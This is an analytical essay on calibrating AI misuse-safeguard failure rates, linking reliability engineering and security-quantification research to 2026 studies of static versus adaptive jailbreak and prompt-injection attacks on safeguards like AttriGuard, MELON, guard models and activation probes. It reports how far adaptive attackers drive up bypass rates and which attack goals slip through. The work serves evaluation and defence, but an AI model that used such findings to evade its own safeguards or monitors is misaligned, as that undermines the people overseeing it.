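# Can AI safeguard failure rates be calibrated when attackers adapt?

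## What does it mean to calibrate a safeguard by how often it fails?

Developers of large AI models use safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer may train the model to refuse, run a classifier (a separate program that screens what users type and what the model answers), or ban accounts that keep asking. Safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, which is when a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for instance to write malware or plan an attack. A user who is refused may try a jailbreak, a technique for getting the answer anyway, such as putting the request inside a story. Developers also use red teams, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and hope they find the jailbreaks before anyone else does.

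Calibrating a safeguard means estimating how often it will fail, stating that estimate as a probability, and comparing it with the failures that follow. Engineers do this for emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants and nuclear reactors. An AI developer could similarly use a year's record of failures to estimate how often a safeguard will fail next year, or on the next model. If the developer states that the safeguard lets through one attempt in a thousand, and 10,000 attempts follow, about ten should succeed. If forty succeed, either the stated figure was wrong or something has changed since. With AI safeguards something usually has changed, because attackers share techniques, developers patch, and new models replace old ones.

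### Failure on demand

A shutdown system spends most of its life doing nothing. What matters is whether it acts on the rare day when the pressure climbs too high, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand: the chance that it fails on one occasion when people need it. IEC 61508, the standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic safety systems, ties four "safety integrity levels" to this number. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out the bands, together with the factor by which a protection at each level cuts the risk:

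| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands are for "low-demand" protections, which *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines as those facing less than one demand a year on average. For protections that face more frequent demands, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. An AI service that meets misuse attempts every hour is therefore well outside the low-demand table, but the table is still the clearest example of engineers defining a protection level by how often the protection fails. The failure rate also converts easily into an accident rate. In Lundteigen's example a protection fails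 once in 200 demands, and if a demand arises once a year, the accident it guards against should happen about once in 200 years.

For hardware, the probability comes from records of broken parts. The 61508 Association works through a shutdown function whose pressure sensors develop hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 5 per ten million hours. If one such sensor is tested once a year, a fault will on average lie hidden for half a year, or about 4,380 hours, so the chance that the sensor is dead at any given moment is about 0.002. The full function has several sensors and valves that back one another up, and its calculated risk reduction is 777, which already allows for causes that disable several parts together. For the same equipment, a larger allowance for such causes lowers the figure to 717, and also accounting for faults that the yearly tests miss lowers it to 295.

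Plant operators then check such figures against experience. Lundteigen explains that they log the failures that tests and real alarms reveal, and regularly recalculate the failure probability from the log. If the probability exceeds what the required level allows, they test more often or replace the equipment. They can test less often if it is well below that limit.

Software has no parts that wear out, and for a long time some specialists thought that it made no sense to give it a failure probability at all. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. But nobody knows in advance which inputs those are, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, names these as the two main sources of uncertainty, and they are enough to make failures look random from outside. (A language model adds some randomness of its own,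 since the same prompt can draw different answers.)

The resulting failure probability depends on both the program and its users. Engineers describe the users' side with an operational profile, the probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in use. Changing the profile changes the failure probability, even if the code stays the same. For a safeguard, the demands that count are harmful requests, so the relevant profile covers what misusers ask for and how they ask for it, including plain requests, requests in other languages and jailbreaks from last month. Ordinary traffic has to be excluded because most requests are harmless, and counting them would make a safeguard that fails against half of all attackers look excellent.

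### What a clean record supports

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from the operational profile, and the safeguard blocks every one. Let p be its probability of failure on demand. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.1% and smaller for any larger p. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 0.1%. In general, the upper bound after n trials without a failure solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 as the number of failure-free demands needed for the same 0.1% bound at that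 confidence level.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure sets only a loose ceiling on a safeguard's failure rate. A safeguard that fails on average once in 2,000 attempts would still get through 3,000 tests without a failure more than a fifth of the time. The method also works when some trials fail. Three failures in 3,000 trials would put the 95% ceiling at roughly 0.26%.

The safety level that a test result supports also depends on the edition of the standard. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces the 2010 edition, in which 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the highest failure rate in the band for level 3. In the earlier edition (IEC, 2000), the same result supports only level 2, because that table requires evidence for the lowest failure rate in each band.

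The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station shows the method at its best. Its computer-based protection system originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported so strong a claim, and a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Engineers later put the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support that figure (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). Testing suited this system because engineers could list the kinds of emergency a reactor may suffer, the right response was nearly always to shut down, and the software returned to the same starting state after each trial.

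IEC's conditions for the calculation amount to four requirements: the system stays the same throughout, testing presents the same mix of demands as actual use, trials are independent, and somebody notices the failures. Each is hard for an AI safeguard to meet, even without considering how attackers respond to it.

IEC lets an assessor count past operation as evidence only if the software version is identical. Bishop and Povyakalo note that in the nuclear setting, a single failure means correcting the program and restarting the tests from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the system. On a strict reading of the same-version requirement, a developer who adjusts a classifier every week never accumulates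 more than a week of evidence.

The ceiling on the failure rate assumes **the same mix of demands** in use as in testing. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much it can rise when the mix changes. They take 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests (0.2% of the total) in the rarest class. If use matches the tests, the ceiling is 0.1%. Suppose the rare class grows to 10.2% of real demands. Six tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% within that class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The ceiling is now forty times higher, although the system and the test results are the same.

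They also propose adding 300 tests in every class, which would increase the total number of tests by half and keep the ceiling at 0.1% for any shift of up to ten percentage points. This requires knowing the classes beforehand. A jailbreak that nobody had thought of at the time of testing is a class with no tests. If it later makes up a tenth of attempts, the overall failure rate could be 10% even though the safeguard passed every test.

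Three thousand rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one independent trial than to 3,000, because whatever stops one of them will probably stop the rest. Statisticians can allow for some of this dependence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative bounds that account for the assessor's doubt about independence.

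A safeguard's failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), who write about self-driving vehicles, suggest in *Bootstrapping confidence* that one trip could count as one trial. For a chatbot, a trial could be one message, one conversation, or everything one person tries in a month. If messages are independent, a safeguard that fails on one message in a thousand will fail at least once for 63% of people who send a thousand. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. They warn that long conversations and agents that carry memory from step to step break the independence assumption and need a different kind of model.

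Calibrating a safeguard by how often it fails requires somebody to notice the failures. It is obvious when a reactor fails to shut down, but a successful jailbreak may leave behind a conversation that looks like any other, and the user has no reason to report it. If reviewers catch one breach in ten, then a year with 3,000 attempts and no known breach supports a ceiling of 1% on the failure rate, ten times what it would be if they caught every breach. This is probably the weakest point in the developer's favorable review of last year's logs, because the number of failures seen depends on the reviewers as well as the safeguard.

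Even when all four conditions hold and there is no attacker, testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would on average have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they found that it still held. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, saying that how low a failure rate can be claimed depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can gather.

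### From failures to harm

A failure probability does not by itself tell anyone how much harm to expect. In the plant, engineers multiply it by the number of demands a year. For misuse it helps to split the yearly number of harmful successes, the misuse rate, into three factors:

misuse rate = attempts made × share that get past the safeguard × share of those that end in harm

Suppose attackers make 20,000 attempts a year and 0.1% get past the safeguard, so there are 20 breaches. If 5% of those breaches lead to real harm, there is one harmful misuse a year. If attempts double, harm doubles too, even though the safeguard is as good as it was.

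A laboratory test bears directly on one of these factors, the share of attempts that get past the safeguard. Testers report this share as the attack success rate, and it describes only the attacks they chose to run. Experiments on the model can't reveal how many attempts people make in the outside world. A developer can estimate that number from logs, which leave out any attempts the monitoring misses. A laboratory can study parts of the third factor, the share of breaches that end in harm, for example by checking whether the model's answers are accurate enough to be useful. But no test of the model can show how many people have the skill, the materials and the will to carry out the harm.

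Multiplying the factors also treats them as more independent than they are. A tighter safeguard stops casual users first, so the people who still get through are likely to be more capable and determined. Halving the number of breaches may therefore reduce harm by much less than half.

### Where an estimate has to carry over

A developer who uses last year's failure rate, or one measured by a red team, may be assuming that it applies in up to three new settings.

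A failure rate measured in testing may have to carry over to use. Littlewood and Strigini report industrial cases in which predictions from testing held up in later operation, where the test inputs were statistically representative of real ones. Red-team exercises seldom aim for representative inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish testing that assesses reliability from testing that looks for faults, and red teams mostly look for faults. For image classifiers and similar models, they measure reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in operation. Much robustness research is instead about whether any small change to an input can fool the classifier. A safeguard can do very well on random inputs even when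 such a change exists, and an attacker has no reason to pick inputs at random.

A measured failure rate may have to carry over from one period to the next. This requires failures to form a stationary process, a random process whose probabilities do not change over time. Littlewood and Strigini describe reliability predictions as a sophisticated form of extrapolation, good only while the future failure process resembles the one already observed. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that if the probability does change over time, testers must estimate a curve instead of a single number, which takes even more testing. In a plant, stationarity is often a fair approximation because the pressure in a pipe does not adapt to the valve's weaknesses. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish security from reliability for much the same reason, since reliability can be studied in a benign environment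 while security requires an account of who is attacking. Researchers had argued as early as 1993 that security has no fixed operational profile.

A measured failure rate may also have to carry over from one model to the next. Reliability engineers know a milder version of this problem. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues examine what can be inferred about a new system from its predecessor's failure history. Engineers have long made such inferences for mechanical equipment, but they are harder to make for software, and the paper proposes a deliberately conservative method. It describes the new system as "thought-to-be-better", and the old record helps only to the extent that the assessor has grounds for thinking so. With AI, a more capable model may also give more useful answers once a jailbreak works, so the share of breaches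 that end in harm can rise even if the new safeguard fails as often as the old one.

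## Why does an intelligent attacker break the assumption of a stable failure rate?

A failure rate stays stable when the mix of demands on a system stays the same, regardless of how earlier demands turned out. Attackers choose each attempt based on the last, so the mix changes as they go. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) tried to work out how much of reliability theory still applies when attackers adapt. At the time, evaluators graded computer systems by levels, such as those in the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", based largely on the safeguards that designers had built in. A higher level was a reason to trust a system more, but it did not show how much longer the system would withstand an attack, or whether it would last longer at all. A list of an AI model's safeguards has the same limitation. The paper proposed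 measuring resistance directly, much as engineers measure reliability by how long a machine runs before it fails.

### Effort in place of time

Most reliability terms carry over easily to security. A failure becomes a breach, and a fault becomes a vulnerability. A breach is any event in which the system violates its security requirements, including unwritten ones the owner could reasonably expect. The system's environment includes attackers as well as ordinary users. The paper uses "attack" broadly to include eavesdropping or bribing an employee, as well as entering input into the system.

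Time is harder to carry over from reliability to security. A pump can break during any hour it runs, so a year without a failure is evidence that it is reliable, but a year without a breach may only mean that nobody tried. Littlewood and colleagues therefore measure the effort attackers spend, including money, time, skill and experience. This effort also includes work the system's owner never sees, such as practising on a different system. Someone might spend a week developing a jailbreak on a model they run at home, then defeat the target model with a single message. The target's logs would show a safeguard that failed on the first try and omit the week of work that preceded it.

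Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach. It is a random quantity, since nobody knows in advance how much they will need. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent an amount of effort e. If R is 0.8 at 100 hours, the system should withstand four out of five attacks of that length. Now write f(e) for the probability density of E, which is how steeply R falls at that point. The hazard rate is

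h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

or the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given that there has been no breach so far.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then R(e) = exp(−λe), and E has an exponential distribution. With λ at 1% per hour, attackers need 100 hours on average, and the system has a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 hours. If it survives, it has the same 37% chance of surviving the next 100, because the attackers' earlier effort doesn't change the hazard rate. This is the security version of a stable failure rate. It requires a stationary process and nearly independent inputs, and Littlewood and colleagues find both conditions plausible for ordinary software in normal use.

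Even if owners knew their system's security function perfectly, they could not estimate how many breaches to expect next year without also knowing how much effort attackers will spend. That effort depends on what the attackers hope to gain. The paper sets the question of attacker effort aside, partly because the data are hard to get and partly because resistance to a given amount of effort seems more like a property of the system.

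### Inputs that nobody had thought of

Engineers who draw up an operational profile for ordinary software assume that they could in principle list all the inputs, even if the list would be too long to write out. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for attacks, because an attacker sometimes has to invent one that nobody has thought of. As attackers learn about a system, they come up with ideas that neither they nor the owner could have imagined at the start, and the probability of those inputs rises from zero. They also abandon approaches that no longer look promising, and the probability of those inputs falls. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that security never has a fixed operational profile.

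An attacker can also learn from failed attempts, which has no parallel in a valve test. The paper gives the example of an attacker who has tried m of a system's n possible passwords without success. She could sell her list of failures to someone else, who would then have a shorter search. As m approaches n, the list becomes worth almost as much as the password. A safeguard that blocks every attempt may still reveal information each time.

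Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) write in *Security Science (SecSci)* that any engineered system works provided that its environment meets certain assumptions. In security, the environment includes people who are trying to make those assumptions false. Pavlovic and Seidel infer that every security claim has a limited lifetime, as cryptographers already accept for keys.

Suppose a safeguard can receive a million different inputs, and ten of them defeat it. Users who pick inputs at random get past it once in 100,000 tries on average. An attacker who tries the inputs in random order without repeating any does only slightly better. The ten successful inputs divide the others into eleven stretches of equal average length, so the attacker reaches the first success after (1,000,000 + 1) / (10 + 1) tries on average, or about 91,000, which is 9% fewer. Experience can help far more. If it lets the attacker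 rule out 99% of the inputs without discarding any of the ten that work, the average search falls to about 900 tries.

Then the searcher posts the winning input on a forum, and everyone who copies it succeeds, so the failure rate for these attempts rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1. The developer has not changed the safeguard, and the same ten inputs still defeat it. If the searcher finds the input on try 91,000 and people then use it in another 9,000 attempts, the safeguard has failed in 9% of the 100,000 attempts. Random inputs would have produced about one failure. A developer who checked the logs just before the searcher found the input would have seen about 91,000 attempts without a failure. The rule of three would have given a ceiling of roughly 1 in 30,000 on the failure rate, which was correct for random inputs.

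Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that inventive attackers invalidate the analogy between security and reliability. Ordinary use also produces inputs that designers could have anticipated but didn't, and to the system's owner both kinds of input are simply ones they had not considered. The paper takes this as a reason to keep using probability to describe security while being wary of the details. That seems right for the first surprise, but not for what happens afterward. If an unusual sensor reading crashes a control program, the same reading is no more likely to arrive the next day, but once an input defeats a safeguard, attackers may well send it thousands of times.

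### Falling and rising success rates

Even if attackers never share anything, the chance of success changes as a single attacker keeps trying. Sensible attackers start with whatever looks most likely to work for the least effort. Once those attempts fail, only worse ideas remain, so the hazard rate falls. But attackers also learn from their own and other people's failures, which pushes the hazard rate up.

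It matters which tendency is stronger, especially when extrapolating from a short test. For example, testers might attack a safeguard for 10 hours at a time, record how often it survives, and assume a constant hazard rate to predict how often it would survive 100 hours. The table shows two invented cases. In one, the hazard rate drops after 10 hours because the attackers have used up their best ideas. In the other, it rises because they have learned how the safeguard behaves.

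| Hazard rate per hour | Survives 10 hours | Predicted to survive 100 hours | Actually survives 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 0.5% | 61% | Under 1% | 39% |
| 0.5%, then 5% | 95% | 61% | 1% |

The testers are too pessimistic if the attackers run out of ideas, and the developer may spend money on protection it did not need. But if the attackers learn, the testers are badly overconfident, and they could not have known this from the 10-hour results.

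Conventional reliability models expect failures to be most frequent soon after a program's release, because users run into the easiest bugs first and the vendor fixes them. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) checked whether security flaws follow the same pattern, using release dates and vulnerability reports for 700 versions of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. In 431 of the 700 versions (62%), the wait from release to the first exploitable vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. With a constant rate, the first wait would be longer only about half the time, and the median ratio would be close to 1.

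Clark and colleagues call this early period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to unfamiliarity. Versions that reused old code had shorter honeymoons, which fits this explanation because attackers already knew the code. Part of the effect may also come from changes in attackers' effort. The study measures waits in days, and a new release may attract less attention than one that has been in use for months. The waits could then shorten because attackers spent more effort per day, even if they weren't getting better. Under either explanation, a vendor's forecast based on the first few months is too low.

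The owner of a system can see a different success rate from the one any single attacker experiences. Littlewood and colleagues give the owner and the attacker separate security functions because each lacks different information. The attacker chooses the next attempts without knowing which would work, while the owner may know the system well but not which attempts are coming. If many attackers are active at once, they will rank their ideas in different orders, so the owner will see a less steep fall in the success rate. The fall probably won't disappear, since attackers tend to agree about what is worth trying first.

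The same paper also argues that an owner might still see a steady rate. This could happen if attackers mostly come one after another and most give up after a little effort. Each one starts with the obvious attempts and leaves before getting to the difficult ones, and the next person starts in the same place. The success rate falls during each visit, but the number of breaches per hour of effort across all visitors stays about the same. This is a plausible picture of the casual misuse of a chatbot, but it assumes that every newcomer starts where the last one did, and the authors concede that it leaves out learning. They add that the effects of learning and of running out of good ideas might roughly cancel, which would also make a constant rate a reasonable approximation, though nobody had the data to check this in 1993.

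A constant hazard rate also implies that a breach is certain if attackers put in enough effort, since R(e) shrinks toward zero as effort grows. But an attacker might reasonably believe that some systems would withstand unlimited effort, so that R(e) levels off above zero. Littlewood and colleagues count this as an argument against the exponential distribution.

### One weakness, many breaches

In the simplest reliability case, engineers leave a fault in place after a failure, perhaps because a repair would cost too much, and failures keep arriving at the same rate as before. In security, however, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some vulnerabilities allow many more breaches with little extra effort after the first, so breaches come in clusters. Their effort variable E therefore covers only the first breach through each vulnerability.

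Clusters make a record of breaches much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose attackers find two new weaknesses a year on average, at random times, and use each one fifty times before the developer closes it. The developer then sees about a hundred breaches a year on average. If those breaches were independent, next year's count would very probably fall between 80 and 120. With clusters, there is a 14% chance of no breaches at all next year, and a 14% chance of 200 or more. A year's record of a hundred breaches therefore gives the developer only about two independent observations to forecast from.

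A similar dependence spoils the adding up of effort across attackers. If all attackers were alike and independent, and every hour of work had the same chance of success, then only the total effort would count:

R(e₁, …, eₙ) = exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ))

where e₁ is the effort of one attacker, e₂ that of another, and so on. A thousand people spending an hour each would be exactly as dangerous as one person spending a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues question whether this is reasonable, and it is easy to think of cases where it fails. If a breach takes at least fifty hours of study, the thousand casual attackers will never manage it, while the persistent one might. The casual attackers may also draw on the same small stock of tricks, so that after the first few dozen people the rest add almost nothing. A million failed attempts by such people are weak evidence about how a safeguard would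 fare against one well-funded team.

But a thousand people who try different things may find something that one person would have missed, and if they exchange notes they can build up the fifty hours of study between them. The paper raises the possibility that cooperating attackers could deliberately divide the approaches among themselves. The idea comes from research on backup software, where programs that teams write using deliberately different methods can in theory be less likely to fail together than programs written independently. Attackers who avoid one another's ideas in the same way would try a wider range of approaches than attackers who work alone. Whether that is worse for the owner than one large attack depends on the system, and the paper leaves the question open.

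### Students as attackers

To get data on these questions, Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording what they did. They recommended starting with systems of modest security, since researchers need breaches to study and attackers would seldom breach a very secure system. Such a test would also allow a form of calibration, because an experimenter who records everything knows about breaches the owner missed. If the owner's estimate proves too optimistic in the test, it would be prudent to correct the estimate for the system in real use as well. This only works if the tame attackers resemble the real ones.

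Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, describe a pilot that they believed to be the first experiment of this kind. The target was 22 Sun workstations sharing one file server, which other people kept using for their normal work. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers and recruited final-year computer engineering students who spent their free time on computers, for example as members of the university computer club. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the server. Nobody planted any weaknesses. The usual administrator ran the system as normal, with fairly little monitoring, and a separate experimenter watched everyone.

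The researchers believed that effort should combine education, skill, experience, time, money and other resources, but they had no scale for comparing a year of experience with a day of work. So they chose students of similar ability, which left time as the main thing that varied. This was sensible for a pilot meant mostly to find out whether such experiments were feasible, but it means that the results describe one fairly narrow kind of attacker.

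Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack goes through three phases. The main evidence in their companion article, *Security intrusion process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), comes from a realistic experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity. In the learning phase, attackers are finding their way around, and a breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and are considerably more likely to succeed. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative attack phase, where they have to invent new ones, and their chance of success falls again.

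Within the standard attack phase, the breaches looked statistically equivalent and the times between them seemed to follow an exponential distribution. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply there. The tendencies that worried Littlewood and colleagues did not show up clearly in this phase, perhaps because they canceled out or because the students knew enough methods that using some up made little difference. Over the whole attack, though, the success rate rises and then falls. Littlewood and colleagues had warned in 1993 that real attacks might fit neither a steadily rising nor a steadily falling hazard rate.

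If most people misusing an AI model are copying known jailbreaks, and neither the jailbreaks nor the safeguard has changed, then the jailbreaks' past success rate may predict their success rate next week. The experiments offer much less help with the innovative phase. Successes in that phase are rare, so it takes a long time to collect enough of them to estimate a rate, and a single success can matter far more than its frequency suggests. Once an attacker publishes a new method, it becomes a standard attack for everyone else. The students were also attacking an ordinary computer system, so tests on language models are needed to measure how much success rates on those models change when attackers adapt.

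### Borrowed numbers and borrowed assumptions

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) drew on one figure from these experiments to estimate how long attackers would need to break into an industrial control system. The paper cites Jonsson for the finding that a team of two non-professionals needed about four hours per breach on average. It was unclear whether this meant four hours for the team or for each member, and another expert had written that preparing a serious attack takes a few days. McQueen and colleagues settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on eight hours as the average for attackers who already have a working method, and they used the same average for novices and experts.

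They had been asked for a number and had hardly any data, and they say openly that some of their assumptions lack validation. But they used an average from a few student teams to estimate risk for industrial equipment, which involves different attackers and a different system. The model also assumes that attackers discover new usable vulnerabilities at a constant rate. This assumption relies on a study of operating systems that could not reject a constant rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant.

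Borrowing of this kind was widespread. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 that tried to express security in numbers, and classified them by their perspective on security, what they quantified, what they assumed and how they validated the result. Many of the assumptions came from other fields, such as reliability theory and economics, without good evidence that they hold for security. For most of the methods, it was still unclear whether they were valid for systems in operation. Researchers had seldom tested the methods against empirical data or used such data to compare them. The idea that these numbers can represent security had not been refuted, but more than 25 years of work had given it little support. Verendel also warns of the risks of relying on methods that have not been properly validated.

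Researchers often assumed that intrusions occur at a constant rate. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) later tested this assumption using every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computer systems over almost three years. If the rate were constant, the times between intrusions would follow an exponential distribution. Holm found that a log-normal distribution fitted those times significantly better, and that a Pareto distribution was the better fit for the time to a system's first intrusion.

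Under a Pareto distribution the hazard rate falls over time, so a computer that has gone a year without an intrusion is less likely to suffer one tomorrow than a computer in its first month. This can happen even if no computer becomes safer. If some computers are much more exposed than others, the exposed ones suffer their first intrusion early, and those still untouched after a year are mostly the sheltered ones. The students in the Swedish experiments were probably more alike than the attackers in Holm's data, and they all worked on the same system, which may partly explain why their breach times looked exponential.

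Holm's results also suggest that the time to compromise gets shorter with each successive intrusion on the same system. The data record when intrusions happened but not how much work they took, so attackers may have been learning, or they may have been returning more often to systems that someone had already compromised. Either way, an owner who used the time before the first intrusion to predict the time before the next would tend to overestimate it.

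## How far do measured failure rates move when attackers adapt?

The students in the Swedish experiments attacked ordinary computers. Researchers study the same question for language models by testing one safeguard twice. A static test uses attacks chosen before the safeguard was built, or without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the result of each attempt to change the next one. The gap between the attack success rates in the two tests indicates how far a developer's failure rate could move once attackers respond to the safeguard. The gap isolates the effect of adaptation only if both tests use the same model, harmful cases and definition of success, and several published comparisons change at least one of these.

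Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks can overturn the results of static tests, and several studies from 2026 build on that finding. Most of these newer studies concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page to get an AI agent that reads it to work for the attacker instead of its user. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the figures for the two may not match, but in both cases the attacker can try again.

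### The same cases, attacked twice

The cleanest comparison comes from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026). The safeguard it describes, also called AttriGuard, reruns each step an agent takes after rewriting the outside text so that any instructions in it are much less able to influence the agent. It then blocks any original action that the agent doesn't repeat in the rerun. In static tests on 882 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, none of four published attacks got past the safeguard. By the rule of three, zero failures in 882 trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.34% on the failure rate.

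Adaptive testing is expensive, so the researchers drew 61 cases at random for it. The attacker had a description of the safeguard, saw its decisions during each attempt and could make 200 attempts per case. Three rival safeguards faced the same treatment: a trained classifier (PIGuard), a language model told to remove planted instructions (PromptArmor) and a system that compares two runs of the agent (MELON). These are the attack success rates with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

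| Safeguard | Static | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The static percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 61, so both tests probably used the same cases. Three of the safeguards had the same static score but adaptive scores ranging from 7% to 82%, so a developer can't correct a static score by multiplying it by a standard factor. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the agent, AttriGuard let through 9.8% of attacks, and the other safeguards let through between 25% and 56%.

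AttriGuard's 6.6% is four cases out of 61, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 14%. All four successful attacks aimed to make the agent open a certain web page. Opening a page can pass for a sensible step in many user tasks, so the safeguard had little basis for blocking it. The measured failure rate therefore depends on how many of the 61 cases had that goal. In real use, attackers choose the mix of goals, which is the operational profile here. The rate would probably be higher if they only wanted the agent to open that page, and might be close to zero if they only wanted to move money.

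### From almost no change to total failure

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared static and adaptive jailbreak results on the same 100 harmful requests. The main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. One test sent the requests unchanged, and another sent versions that a search program had optimized with knowledge of the safeguard it faced.

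A guard model, a separate language model that screens requests and answers, blocked 98% of the plain requests and 96% of the optimized ones. A probe, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activity, blocked 89% of the plain requests and none of the optimized ones. On Llama 2, which has stronger refusal training, the block rate for the same type of probe fell from 94% to 49%. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked every copy of one well-known kind of attack but none of the optimized requests.

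These rates measure blocking, and a request that gets past a filter may still draw a useless answer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed graded the answers, the unprotected model gave harmful ones to 7% of plain requests and 74% of optimized ones. With the guard model in place, the rates were 0% and 3%. But a different kind of attacker with one thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time, so the 3% rate had as much to do with the first attacker as with the guard.

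A safeguard can also fail completely against an attack that isn't aimed at it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns what safe activity inside a model looks like and flags departures from it. In static tests on Llama 3 8B, the detector rated a random unsafe response as more unusual than a random safe one about 94% of the time. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, it caught 46% of unsafe ones. The researchers then ran an adaptive attack on 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49 of them, and on 47 with a smaller model, and the detector flagged none in either case.

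The attacker in this test tried to get past the model's refusals and ignored the detector. Chen and colleagues expect that someone who also targeted the detector would do at least as well, and they claim only that the detector finds new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to it. The static scores come from different data, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, but it is far too large to be chance. If the detector still caught 46% of unsafe responses, the probability of missing 50 in a row would be less than one in a trillion.

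### Attempts, feedback and knowledge

These studies differ in their models, safeguards and attackers, so comparing their gaps can't show what makes a gap large. The few experiments that changed one thing at a time are more useful.

In AttriGuard's tests, a static trial is one attempt, while an adaptive trial is up to 200 attempts on the same case, so some of the gap in failure rates could come from the number of attempts alone. If every attempt against MELON had the same 0.86% chance of success, 200 attempts would break 82% of cases, which is the adaptive result. MELON's worst static result on the full 882 cases was 0.79%, close to that 0.86%. But a constant 0.86% chance would have broken about five of the 61 cases in the first ten attempts, and the adaptive attacker broke 25, so it was doing more than repeating attempts with the same chance of success.

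The attacker broke 25 more cases in the next 190 attempts, and another five when the researchers raised the limit from 200 attempts to 500. The average chance of breaking a still unbroken case fell from about 5% per attempt in the first ten attempts to 0.6% in the next 190 and 0.2% in the last 300. This fits the falling hazard rate that Littlewood and colleagues expected, though differences among the cases could also produce it, as with the computers in Holm's study. A tester who stopped after ten attempts and assumed a constant hazard rate would have predicted that practically every case would break within 200, but 11 did not.

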